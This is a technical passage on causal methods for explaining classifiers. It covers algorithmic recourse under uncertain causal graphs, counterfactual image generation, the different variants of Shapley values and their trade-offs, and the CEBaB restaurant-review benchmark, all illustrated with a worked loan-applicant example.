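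The direction of the arrow matters as much as its existence. Suppose debt influences income instead. If x1 and u follow the normal distributions assumed earlier, the equation x1 = 0.5·x2 + v fits the past applicants exactly as well as the original one, and this applicant's v is −1. Her score is then 2·(0.5·x2 − 1) − x2 = −2, whatever her debt is.

| Action | If income influences debt | If debt influences income |
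|---|---|---|
| Raise x1 only | needs +1.33 | needs +1 |
| Lower x2 only | needs −2 | never works |
| Raise x1 by 0.8 and bring x2 down to −0.4 | works | works |

The classifier and the list of past applicants are the same in both columns, so she can't tell from them whether paying off debt will help.

### The cheapest action that works

Algorithmic recourse means advising people on how to reverse a decision that a classifier made about them. In their paper on minimal interventions, Karimi and colleagues look for the set of interventions that flips the decision at the lowest cost. They compute the new value of each feature as follows:

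- If the person changes feature i directly, it becomes x_i + δ_i.
- Otherwise it becomes x_i + f_i(new causes) − f_i(old causes), where f_i is the feature's equation without the noise.

The noise cancels in the second line, so the formula covers all three steps at once. For the applicant's debt it gives 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, as before.

They prove that, in general, copying the changes from a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the changed features influence no other features. Even when the copied changes are feasible and work, the best intervention takes no more effort than they do.

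Ignoring the graph can make the advice too demanding as well as too weak. In one published example, a bank approves a loan when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. A man with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. Without the graph, the advice would be to earn $25,000 more or save $5,000 more. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to his balance, which is enough to close the gap (10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 25,000).

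Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on a German credit dataset, with a graph connecting gender, age, loan amount and repayment time. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years. The intervention requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which took 42% less effort by the researchers' measure. For 50 rejected people, the older approach required on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression classifier and 65% more with a decision tree. These estimates depend on the accuracy of the linear equations the researchers fitted to the graph's connections, and nobody tested them by following the advice and reapplying.

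With a graph, a method can also distinguish features that a person can change directly from those that change only as a result of other changes. A credit score, for example, can improve because savings did. Some actions add to a feature without replacing its usual causes. Someone who borrows money from family to raise his balance will presumably continue to save from his salary. For such cases, Karimi and colleagues provide a second formula, which keeps the feature's equation and adds δ_i.

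The results still depend heavily on the cost function. If cost is the sum of absolute changes, the loan applicant's lowest-cost option is to raise x1 by 1 while holding x2 at 0. This has a cost of only 1, because a feature that ends where it started adds nothing to the sum. In reality, she would have to resist borrowing more as her income grew. Karimi and colleagues recognise that holding a feature still can take effort, but someone has to decide how much cost to assign to that effort.

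Their guarantee holds only if the graph and equations are correct, there are no hidden common causes, and the noise can be recovered uniquely from the equations. The equations must also still hold when the person acts.

### When only the graph is known

Suppose the bank knows that income influences debt but must estimate the slope from past applicants, and gets 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. A rise of 1.33 in x1 is enough only if the true slope is 0.5 or less, which has a probability of about one half. A rise of 1.54 is enough for any slope up to 0.7, two standard errors above the estimate.

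In their paper on imperfect causal knowledge, Karimi and colleagues extend this idea to curves, using Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over possible curves, which narrows where there are many data points and stays wide where there are few. An action is acceptable if the expected probability of approval is at least

0.5 + γ × (standard deviation of that probability)

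where the user chooses γ. A larger γ gives safer and usually more expensive advice.

Even when the causal graph is correct, the type of equation fitted to the data can make a big difference to whether recommended actions work. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) simulated three features with nonlinear equations, supplied the correct graph, and estimated the equations from 128 examples. When the fitted equations were straight lines, only 64.8% of the recommended actions worked under the true equations. With Gaussian processes, 99.4% worked, but the share of people who received any recommendation fell from 99.5% to 89.3%.

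### Several graphs for the same data

Data can determine the direction of some arrows in a causal graph. If X and Y both influence Z but are otherwise unrelated, they are independent overall but dependent among cases with the same Z. The pattern is reversed in a chain (X → Z → Y) or a fork (X ← Z → Y), so an algorithm can distinguish these from the first structure. But chains and forks produce the same pattern as each other, so the algorithm usually returns a set of graphs that fit the data equally well.

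Li and colleagues look for actions that work under every graph in the set. In their mortgage example, the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder one, which sets both savings and debt, works under both. The last row of the loan table shows the same thing.

An action that works under every graph may not exist. In a deliberately difficult example with 20 features, a person could change only one feature, and 20 graphs fitted the data. All 100 simulated people could get a valid recommendation when the set contained 15 graphs or fewer, but fewer people could when it contained more. The researchers then allowed recommendations to fail under some graphs. When a recommendation had to succeed under 60% of the 20 graphs, all 100 people got one. At 80%, 95 people did, and at 90%, only 38 did.

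Li and colleagues tested the drawback of this leniency on chains of 20 features, where the data couldn't show which feature the chain started with. The table gives results for 1,000 simulated people, with equations estimated by Gaussian processes.

| Action must work under | People who got a recommendation | Passed a second check in the estimated models | Worked under the true model |
|---|---|---|---|
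| all 20 graphs | 341 | 229 | 251 |
| at least 16 of 20 graphs | 436 | 436 | 184 |

The lenient rule gave advice to 95 more people, but 67 fewer succeeded, because the true graph could be among the four that failed. All of its recommendations passed the second check, so the person giving the advice would have had no warning.

Uncertainty about the direction of one more arrow can greatly reduce the share of people who get a recommendation that works under every possible graph. In a partly simulated loan study with four possible graphs, that share was 20% when applicants couldn't change their savings directly. It fell to 1.9% when the researchers also treated the direction between income and savings as unknown, which doubled the number of graphs to eight. When applicants could change their savings directly, the share stayed above 92% with either four or eight graphs.

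### A missing common cause

Li and colleagues assume that no hidden variable influences two of the features. If one does, the true graph may not be among the candidates, and an action that works under every candidate can still fail.

For example, suppose that wealthy parents help their children get well-paid jobs and also give them money, and that salary has no effect on savings. Salaries and balances would still rise together in the bank's records, but when the man with the $75,000 salary gets his $10,000 raise, his balance stays at $25,000. His total is then $85,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $210,000, and the bank refuses him again.

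*Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2020) allows for hidden common causes if the user marks them in the graph. The model draws many possible values for the hidden cause and gives more weight to those that make the observed case more likely. The user still has to know which variables share a hidden cause, and even that may not be enough. The loan applicants' income and debt have a covariance of 0.5, which could come entirely from an arrow with a slope of 0.5, or from an arrow with a slope of 0.2 and a hidden cause that contributes the other 0.3. Both explanations fit the data equally well but imply different advice.

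### Is a local graph enough?

Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, propose a way around the problem of choosing between graphs. They define the effect of a yes-or-no feature X_i on the output Y as

P(Y = 1 | do(X_i = 1), do(others = x′)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X_i = 0), do(others = x′))

Every other feature stays fixed at its value in x′, so the arrows between features make no difference and only those into the output matter. These can be identified from data because a classifier's output doesn't influence its inputs, so any arrow between an input and the output must point to the output.

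The method takes a list of inputs and the classifier's predictions for them. It first uses independence tests to find the features directly linked to the output. Then it compares the predictions for X_i = 1 and X_i = 0 among examples that agree on the other linked features. Li and colleagues applied it to a random forest that predicts income from census data. For one person predicted to have a low income, being unmarried contributed 0.307 to the prediction and having no college education contributed 0.097.

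The theorem behind the method assumes no hidden common causes and that every direct influence leaves a statistical trace. The second assumption can fail for a classifier. Suppose the output is 1 exactly when two independent coin-toss features differ. Neither feature alone is correlated with the output, so a test of single features would discard both. The method partly compensates by also testing combinations of the discarded features.

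A local graph is enough for this definition, which concerns only the classifier. In the loan example, the effect of x1 on the score is 2 per unit, which can be read from the classifier's formula. The applicant needs the other figure, 1.5, which depends on the arrow from income to debt that the definition leaves out. Anyone who can query the classifier can measure the effect that this definition covers by changing one input and holding the rest fixed. Learning it from data is mainly useful to someone who has only a record of past predictions.

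### From attributes to counterfactual images

Parafita and Vitrià's 2019 method intervenes on labelled attributes of photographs, which are the variables of its causal graph. After intervening on one attribute, it draws new values for the attributes downstream, generates the corresponding images and averages the classifier's outputs.

The method skips the first of Pearl's steps, inferring the noise, and instead redraws the noise for every attribute downstream of the intervention. For the loan applicant with x1 set to 0, u would then average 0 instead of staying at 0.5. Her score would average 0, and she would be approved in half of the draws. This result describes people with an average income in general and leaves out that this applicant borrows more than is typical. Parafita and Vitrià redraw the noise because, for an attribute with several categories, the result of reusing it depends on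 arbitrary details of how the model turns noise into a category. Their 2020 model restores the inference step for continuous variables, using neural networks that can run backwards from a value to its noise.

The 2019 method was tested on 3D Shapes, a collection of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes that contains every combination of six factors, including floor colour and wall colour. Each counterfactual image could therefore be looked up instead of generated. The test used an invented causal structure in which a hidden "type" influenced the floor colour but not the wall colour, and the two colours together determined the brightness. A classifier learned to predict the type from the image. For one scene that the classifier got wrong, every value of every factor was tried, with 100 samples for each. Only changing the floor colour corrected the error.

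The experiment shows that the procedure can give a clear answer when its requirements are fully met. It doesn't show how much the graph contributed, because Parafita and Vitrià did not compare the result with one obtained without the graph.

They also acknowledged that no existing generator met their needs. They needed one that could preserve everything in the photograph that the graph doesn't cover and produce combinations that are rare in the data, such as a woman with a moustache. Two image editors they tried got worse as more attributes changed at once, which matters because one intervention can change many attributes. A third generator could handle rare combinations but couldn't start from a particular photograph.

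### Better generators since 2019

*Deep Structural Causal Models* (Pawlowski et al., 2020) uses neural networks to carry out all three steps for images. The image is the last variable in the graph, with arrows into it from the attributes. The image's noise term represents everything the attributes don't determine, such as a person's identity or the background. Later researchers kept this scheme but replaced the generator, moving from VAEs and GANs to diffusion models.

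*Causal-Adapter* (2026) adds causal control to Stable Diffusion without retraining it:

1. Given a graph and attribute labels, it learns an equation for each attribute that has causes in the graph.
2. It converts the attribute values into the kind of embeddings that Stable Diffusion uses for words, and trains an additional network to steer the image with them.
3. To edit a photograph, it runs the diffusion process backwards to recover the image's noise, changes one attribute, updates the attributes downstream, and generates a new image from the same noise.

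Training takes up to a day on one graphics card, and each image takes 5 to 7 seconds. This doesn't involve the classifier being explained, so a user who has the generator needs only query access to a classifier to explain it.

In 2024, Melistas and colleagues published a benchmark for such generators. It measures whether the intended attribute changed, how well the generator rebuilds an image when nothing should change, how realistic its images are, and whether the edits are minimal. The next table shows some results for CelebA, using a causal graph in which age and gender influence beards and baldness. The first four columns give F1 scores for the changed attribute (higher is better), and lower is better in the last two.

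| Generator | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness | Rebuilding error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 35.0 | 90.9 | 29.6 | 41.2 | 0.282 | 59.4 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 65.4 | 94.9 | 44.1 | 61.1 | 0.122 | 35.7 |
| GAN | 41.3 | 98.2 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 0.276 | 27.9 |
| Causal-Adapter | 58.5 | 99.9 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 0.017 | 8.2 |

Causal-Adapter preserved the original photograph far better than the other methods. The hierarchical VAE did better on age and baldness, but it had extra training against a classifier, which left visible artefacts. Causal-Adapter also had the worst score for minimal edits, by a small margin. On brain scans, it matched or slightly improved on the hierarchical VAE's control of brain and ventricle volume, and its FID was 9.1, compared with 74.7 for the hierarchical VAE.

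So the generator that Parafita and Vitrià lacked now largely exists for faces and brain scans. But a realistic image can still be the wrong counterfactual, because running a diffusion model backwards recovers the noise only approximately, and *Causal-Adapter* does not prove that the recovered noise is correct.

### Images made with the wrong graph

Causal-Adapter also tests its method without the correct graph, using drawings of a pendulum and a light whose positions determine the length and position of a shadow. The table gives the average error in the shadow's length.

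| Graph | After moving the pendulum | After moving the light |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.143 | 0.235 |
| one incorrect arrow | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| correct | 0.028 | 0.051 |

A partly wrong graph was much better than none here, but it doubled the error for the light. Without any graph, moving the light could also move the pendulum.

The results on brain scans are less clear. After an intervention on brain volume, the error in brain volume was 0.090 with the correct graph and 0.145 with an incorrect one. After an intervention on sex, it was 0.110 with the correct graph but 0.030 with the incorrect one. Errors in ventricle volume hardly differed. No true counterfactual scans exist for comparison, since nobody can scan the same patient with a different sex. A measured error can show that an image doesn't match its intended attribute values, but not that the graph led to the wrong values.

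Causal-Adapter can also learn the graph along with the equations. On three benchmarks, it found more of the expected arrows than three established algorithms did. But the paper acknowledges that recovering a full graph for faces or brain scans from observation alone remains fundamentally difficult.

### For images, the graph brings the labels with it

For loan applications, the only extra requirement is a graph, and the new column values can go straight into the classifier. For images, someone must first choose the attributes and label them in every training image, because the equations are fitted to those values. An unnamed latent factor can't easily replace an attribute, since nobody would know which arrows to draw to it.

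Causal-Adapter's training set for CelebA had 162,770 photographs, each labelled with four attributes. Labelling them would take about 250 hours at the earlier estimate of 1.4 seconds per label. Drawing the graph takes less time but requires more knowledge. Four attributes form 6 pairs, and for each pair somebody has to decide whether there is an arrow and which way it points. All 40 CelebA attributes form 780 pairs, and the 312 bird attributes in CUB form 48,516.

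General image editors that follow written instructions seem to avoid both requirements, but their users have to know which other attributes should change and ask for those changes. For the brain scans, the researchers put the causal graph into the prompt by writing that age affects brain volume, which in turn affects ventricle volume. On a sample of CelebA faces, three of these editors made people bald in 76% to 94% of cases, compared with 40% for Causal-Adapter. They did worse on age, with 34% to 62% compared with 72%.

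The researchers also tested Causal-Adapter on 100 full-body photographs with varied poses and backgrounds, which they labelled by hand for age, gender and beard. They switched off the causal model for these photographs because they thought it too hard to build a comprehensive causal graph for ordinary pictures of people.

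## Shapley values with and without a causal graph

An applicant who plans to raise her income needs to know how that will affect her debt. Researchers disagree about whether someone who only wants to explain a score needs to know this too. Shapley values make a good test case because all versions use the same basic formula, but only some use a causal graph.

### Dividing a score among the features

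Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a classifier, the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between one person's score and the average score. The features join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the expected score when it joins. The Shapley value of feature i is its average credit over all possible orders:

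φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ_orders [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is the set of features that joined before i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known.

No other rule meets all four of these conditions:

- The credits add up to the whole difference (the property called completeness earlier).
- A feature that never changes v gets nothing.
- Two features that always change v by the same amount get equal credit.
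- If v is the sum of two functions, the credits are the sums of the credits for each function.

The Shapley formula doesn't define the value function v. A classifier can't process an input with missing features, so someone has to decide what values to put in their place.

The loan applicant with income x1 = −1 and debt x2 = 0 has a score of 2·x1 − x2 = −2. The average score is 0, so the Shapley values divide −2 points between the two features. In every version, v is 0 when neither feature is known and −2 when both are. The versions can differ when only one is known.

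### Four ways to fill in the blanks

To compute *marginal* Shapley values, we fill the blanks with data from randomly chosen past applicants. Average debt is 0, so v(x1) = 2·(−1) − 0 = −2. Average income is also 0, so v(x2) = 0. Income contributes −2 whether we add it first or second, so the credits are −2 for income and 0 for debt. This version needs only the classifier's outputs and a sample of past applicants.

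*Conditional* values take the known features into account when averaging over the unknown ones. Applicants with an income of −1 have an average debt of −0.5, so v(x1) = −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. Applicants with average debt have average income, so v(x2) is still 0. If income comes first, it contributes −1.5 and debt contributes −0.5. If debt comes first, it contributes 0 and income contributes −2. The averages are −1.75 for income and −0.25 for debt. Conditional values also require a model of which feature values occur together. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this requirement as their disadvantage.

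Asymmetric Shapley values (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) use the same v but only count orders in which known causes join before their effects. If income influences debt, income must join first and gets −1.5. Debt gets −0.5 because the applicant owes 0.5 more than is typical for her income. The user has to provide an ordering, but it can be partial, such as "age comes before education".

*Causal* values average over every order of the features but define v(S) as the expected score after an intervention on the features in S. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposed them. If income influences debt, setting income to −1 lowers the average debt to −0.5, so v(x1) = −1.5. Setting debt to 0 doesn't affect income, so v(x2) = 0 and the credits are (−1.75, −0.25). Ideally the user has a complete causal model. The practical version requires a model of the data and a partial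 causal ordering of the features. For each group of features that the user can't order, the user also has to specify whether they share a hidden cause or influence one another.

The next table gives the credits to (x1, x2) under three causal structures that all fit the same past applicants.

| Version | Needs besides outputs | Income influences debt | Debt influences income | Hidden common cause |
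|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | sample of applicants | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Conditional | model of the data | (−1.75, −0.25) | (−1.75, −0.25) | (−1.75, −0.25) |
| Asymmetric | model of the data, ordering | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−2, 0) | (−1.75, −0.25) |
| Causal | model of the data, graph or annotated ordering | (−1.75, −0.25) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |

Conditional and causal values agree in the first structure only because this applicant has average debt. An applicant with an income of −1 and a debt of 1 has a score of −3. Her conditional credits are (−2.25, −0.75), and her causal credits are (−1.75, −1.25). People with high debt tend to earn more, so observing only a debt of 1 leaves the expected score at 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. Giving someone that debt would lower the expected score by 1.

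Heskes and colleagues also divide each credit into a direct and an indirect part. For the first applicant, income's causal credit of −1.75 consists of a direct part of −2 and an indirect part of +0.25, which comes through the lower debt that usually goes with a low income. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

### KernelSHAP

With 20 features, an exact calculation needs v for more than a million sets. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, approximates the values from a sample of these sets. Following the description by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, it works like this:

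1. Draw sets of features at random. A set with s of the n features has a weight of (n − 1) / (C·s·(n − s)), where C is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a single feature has a weight of 0.25 and a pair has 0.125.
2. For each set, keep the person's values for the features in it and fill in the others from several past cases. Query the classifier and average the outputs.
3. Fit a linear model with one coefficient per feature to these averages, and force the coefficients to add up to the whole difference. They are the estimated Shapley values.

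The last step resembles LIME, but the formula fixes the weights, whereas LIME's user chooses how quickly they fall with distance.

The second step computes marginal values. Lundberg and Lee defined v conditionally and used the marginal version as an approximation, assuming that the features were independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued instead that the conditional definition was wrong and that v should be defined marginally.

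### Numbers on a form

Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's real income from the income entered into the classifier. Anyone can change the entered income without changing the other entries, however real incomes and debts are related. Intervening on the entered income therefore leaves debt with its usual distribution, so v(x1) is −2 under every causal graph. This calculation requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any classifier.

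The loan example supports using marginal credit. If we change income (x1) from −1 to 0 on the form and leave x2 at 0, the score rises from −2 to 0, as income's marginal credit of −2 suggests. Its conditional credit of −1.75 would wrongly suggest a rise of 1.75.

Their second argument concerns features that the classifier ignores. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree and the classifier returns the first. When both are 1, conditional values give each feature a credit of 0.25, even though changing the second would never affect the output.

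Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model without body mass index to predict death within five years. Conditional values still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with features the model uses, such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers left out. They acknowledge that other methods, such as correlation analysis, can find such substitutes.

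Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of human activity. They defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, which is also the formula for its marginal value in a linear model. Marginal values came closer to the true contributions, but they could differ from them only through estimation error. The experiments therefore don't show whether this definition is right.

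### Impossible applicants

Critics object that marginal Shapley values depend on inputs that could never occur. In Frye and colleagues' census data example, filling in omitted attributes at random can produce a husband who has never married. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a generative model to avoid such inputs.

The loan score is linear, so unrealistic combinations of income and debt don't distort its average, but such combinations can distort the average of a nonlinear classifier. Suppose the columns "married" and "has a spouse" always agree, and half of all applicants have "yes" in both. The classifier returns 1 for two yeses and 0 for two noes. Its training data didn't include the other two combinations, and it happens to return 5 for "married, no spouse" and 0 for "unmarried, has a spouse".

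For a married applicant, the marginal credits are +1.5 for "married" and −1 for "has a spouse". Having a spouse seems to count against her only because the marginal calculation includes married people without spouses. The conditional credits are 0.25 each.

A developer might still want to know about the 5, since the classifier would return it if someone filled in the form incorrectly, but the applicant learns nothing about her own case from it.

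*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a compromise that computes marginal values using only combinations that resemble the data. This reduces the problem of impossible inputs, but the user again needs a model of which combinations are realistic.

### Influence through other features

Heskes and colleagues raise a different objection, that marginal values ignore causes that act through other features. They trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared two days in 2012 when the temperature was about 13 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October, which is low for the season, and 6,241 for 3 December, which is high.

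Marginal values explained both days almost entirely by temperature. Asymmetric values mostly credited the season. Causal values credited both temperature and season, so they could reflect that 13 degrees is cool for October but warm for December. Heskes and colleagues consider this the most natural explanation, but they didn't test it on users and say that user studies are still needed.

Frye and colleagues found a larger difference in a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When age, sex, native country and race had to be added before the other features, sex got the largest credit, about 3% of the model's accuracy. In these data, sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and much of the credit had gone to those features in the ordinary values.

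The loan example supports this objection too. Raising the applicant's real income by 1 adds 1.5 to her score once the resulting change in debt is counted. Income's marginal credit of −2 doesn't match the size of this effect, and neither does its causal credit of −1.75, because that average includes orders in which debt is already fixed. The asymmetric credit of −1.5 does match. Someone who wants advice on what to change should therefore compute the effect of the action itself, as recourse methods do.

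### What an ordering adds

Brain recordings provide a clearer test of asymmetric values because the order of the measurements is known. Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings with 178 time steps. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the whole recording. With asymmetric values, which add earlier steps before later ones, the credit per step fell by a factor of about 100 after 25 steps, which suggests that the rest of the recording added little. To check this, they trained a separate model on the first part of the recording for every possible length. The accuracies of these models closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values.

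Another experiment used two simulated datasets of university admissions. In the first, the university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, but only because women more often applied to the more competitive department. In the second, unrecorded referrals also favoured men. Frye and colleagues added the department before gender, so gender's credit measured what it contributed once the department was known. This credit was close to zero in the first dataset but not in the second.

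The ordering may not have been necessary, though. The admission rule in the first dataset doesn't use gender, so a classifier that learned the rule perfectly wouldn't use it either, and gender's marginal Shapley value would also be zero. In the second dataset, gender helps predict the missing referrals, so both kinds of Shapley value for gender should be nonzero.

Asymmetric Shapley values can also change abruptly when the user adds an arrow of zero strength to the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when two binary features differ and 0 otherwise. If both features are 0, the output is 0.5 below average, and each feature gets a value of −0.25. Adding a zero-strength arrow from the first feature to the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and −0.5, while causal Shapley values stay at −0.25 each.

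Li and colleagues, whose local-graph method holds every other feature fixed, consider it unclear whether asymmetric Shapley values represent causal effects. In the loan table, income's asymmetric value does represent its causal effect when income influences debt. If income and debt instead share a hidden common cause, income's asymmetric value is −1.75, but setting income to −1 would leave debt unchanged and lower the expected score by 2.

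### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the two sides answer different questions. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they credit only features the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they also reflect correlations between features. They recommend marginal values for most explanations of a model and conditional values for discovering relationships in the data, and they tested each recommendation in an experiment.

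In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to 10 of them with their average values, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when the ranking used marginal Shapley values.

This result was almost guaranteed because the log-odds are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its average changes them by exactly that feature's marginal value. The experiment also left every other feature unchanged, so it measured the effect of editing the application rather than changing the applicant's circumstances.

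The second experiment used gene activity data from patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes than marginal values did because they spread credit over the group. But marginal values also found more with a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. A researcher can therefore get some of the benefit of conditional values by choosing another model.

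Being true to the data doesn't guarantee a correct account of what causes what. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a diabetes test on a patient who has eaten breakfast. Blood glucose depends on both diabetes and carbohydrates:

glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise

Before the test, the probability of diabetes is 15%, whatever the patient ate for breakfast. With a glucose reading of 133, the probability is about 50% if the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrates, but only 2% if the patient ate 85. It is lower after a large breakfast because the breakfast explains the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative relevance, and a reader could wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

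A classifier trained on these data should lower its prediction when carbohydrates are higher, so a negative value would correctly explain the classifier and would be wrong only as a statement about breakfast and diabetes. To answer the medical question, Martin and Haufe observe the feature of interest but intervene on the others. Intervening on the glucose level breaks its link with diabetes and breakfast, and carbohydrates then get a value of zero.

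They also simulated 3,000 linear causal models with eight features and noise that lets an algorithm recover the graph from the data. Observing a feature that is a shared effect, as glucose is here, often changed another feature's apparent importance considerably, whereas intervening on it did not. In real protein data with a known graph, their method preserved a slight positive association that conditional values had blurred or reversed. This result is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true importance of each protein.

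### The cost of each version

For a linear model, each marginal value takes one subtraction and one multiplication. Exact conditional values take much more computation. Even when the n features follow a normal distribution, Chen and colleagues' calculation takes time proportional to n³·2ⁿ. They can do most of the calculation once and reuse the result for every person, but it is still impractical for models with many features. Sampling reduces the computation, though the estimates converge more slowly when the features are strongly correlated.

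According to Heskes and colleagues, causal Shapley values are no more complex to compute than conditional ones, so the main additional requirement is causal knowledge. Martin and Haufe's method is harder to scale because it fits two models for every pairing of a feature with a set of other features, which means up to 2,048 fits for eight features.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) studies do-SHAP, a version of Shapley values that requires a full causal graph. It shows why the graph is needed using a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. If we set someone's education to a university degree, marginal Shapley values leave seniority unchanged, although education influences it. Conditional values change both seniority and age, although a degree doesn't affect age. do-SHAP uses the graph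 to change seniority and leave age as it was.

Previously, do-SHAP could require a separate formula and separately trained models for every set of features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model that works for every set. They also found a way to skip many of the sets, but the remaining number can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

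## Tests of methods with different requirements against known effects

For the loan applicant, the gradient for x1 is 0.21, Integrated Gradients gives −0.38, and the nearest counterfactual is a change of (+0.8, −0.4). All three are correct, but they are different quantities, so nobody can rank them by accuracy. To compare methods with different requirements, researchers first have to convert each result into a prediction of the same quantity, such as how much the output changes when one attribute changes.

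To test an explanation method against a known effect, researchers need to know how much the model's output actually changes when an attribute changes. For a loan form, they can find this with two queries to the model, one before and one after changing the attribute. For a text or photograph, they need a second version that differs only in that attribute, and such pairs rarely exist. Many comparisons therefore use a substitute, such as how quickly the class probability falls as pixels are removed.

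### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to write such pairs. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and asked the writers to change one aspect of a review and leave everything else alone. The four aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unknown (not mentioned). In a shortened example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter, and readers give it four stars. When the review is edited to call the lobster terrible, they give it two.

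The edits added 12,790 texts, bringing the collection to 15,089. At $0.25 each, the new texts cost about $3,200 before labelling. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal of the edit.

Abraham and colleagues then trained several networks, including BERT, a language network from 2018, to predict the star rating. The true effect of an edit is the difference between the network's outputs for the two versions. The table shows the average effect, in stars, of changing an aspect from negative to positive.

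| Aspect | Effect on readers' ratings | Effect on BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT gives service and ambiance more weight than readers do. A correct explanation of BERT should therefore report 1.42 for service, even though the correct figure for readers is 0.98.

### Three ways to be wrong

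Each explanation method has to predict how an edit changes the network's five class probabilities. Abraham and colleagues compare the predicted change with the actual one in three ways:

- *L2* is the straight-line distance between the two.
- *Cosine distance* compares only their directions. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions.
- *Norm difference* compares only their sizes.

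Suppose there are two classes and the actual change is (−0.6, +0.6). A method that predicts (−0.3, +0.3) has a cosine distance of 0, and its L2 error and norm difference are both 0.42. A method that predicts (+0.6, −0.6) has a norm difference of 0, but its cosine distance is 2 and its L2 error is 1.70. A method that always predicts almost no change has an L2 error about equal to the size of the true effect, which can seem acceptable when effects are small.

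All seven methods in the test use labelled aspects, but they need different access to the network:

- *Approximate counterfactuals*, the baseline, finds a real review with the same four aspect labels as the edited text would have. It subtracts the network's output for the original from its output for this other review.
- *S-Learner* fits a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the aspect labels, then changes one label in the regression.
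- *CONEXP* compares the average output for all reviews with good food, for example, with the average for all reviews with bad food.
- *TCAV* returns the directional derivative for each class here, instead of the share of positive ones.
- *ConceptSHAP* computes Shapley values for attributes that it represents as directions in the activations.
- *INLP* trains a linear classifier to detect an aspect in the activations, removes the direction that it uses, and repeats this ten times.
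- *CausaLM* trains another version of the language model to forget one aspect while retaining the aspect most correlated with it.

None of them receives a full causal graph. The next table gives their errors for BERT, where lower is better.

| Method | Access | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate counterfactuals | outputs | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | outputs | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
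| CONEXP | outputs | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | activations | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | retraining | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | activations and gradients | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | activations | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | none | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The baseline did best on norm difference and was close to the best on cosine distance. S-Learner, which is hardly more complicated, did best on L2. On GPT-2, another language model, S-Learner matched or beat the baseline on all three measures. INLP's good cosine result did not hold on GPT-2, where it scored 1.00, no better than chance.

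Someone with labelled reviews and the network's outputs would therefore have gained little from using any of these methods to examine the network's internals. A new method that needs activations or retraining should at least outperform a search for a similar review. Before 2022, researchers had no natural text on which to test this.

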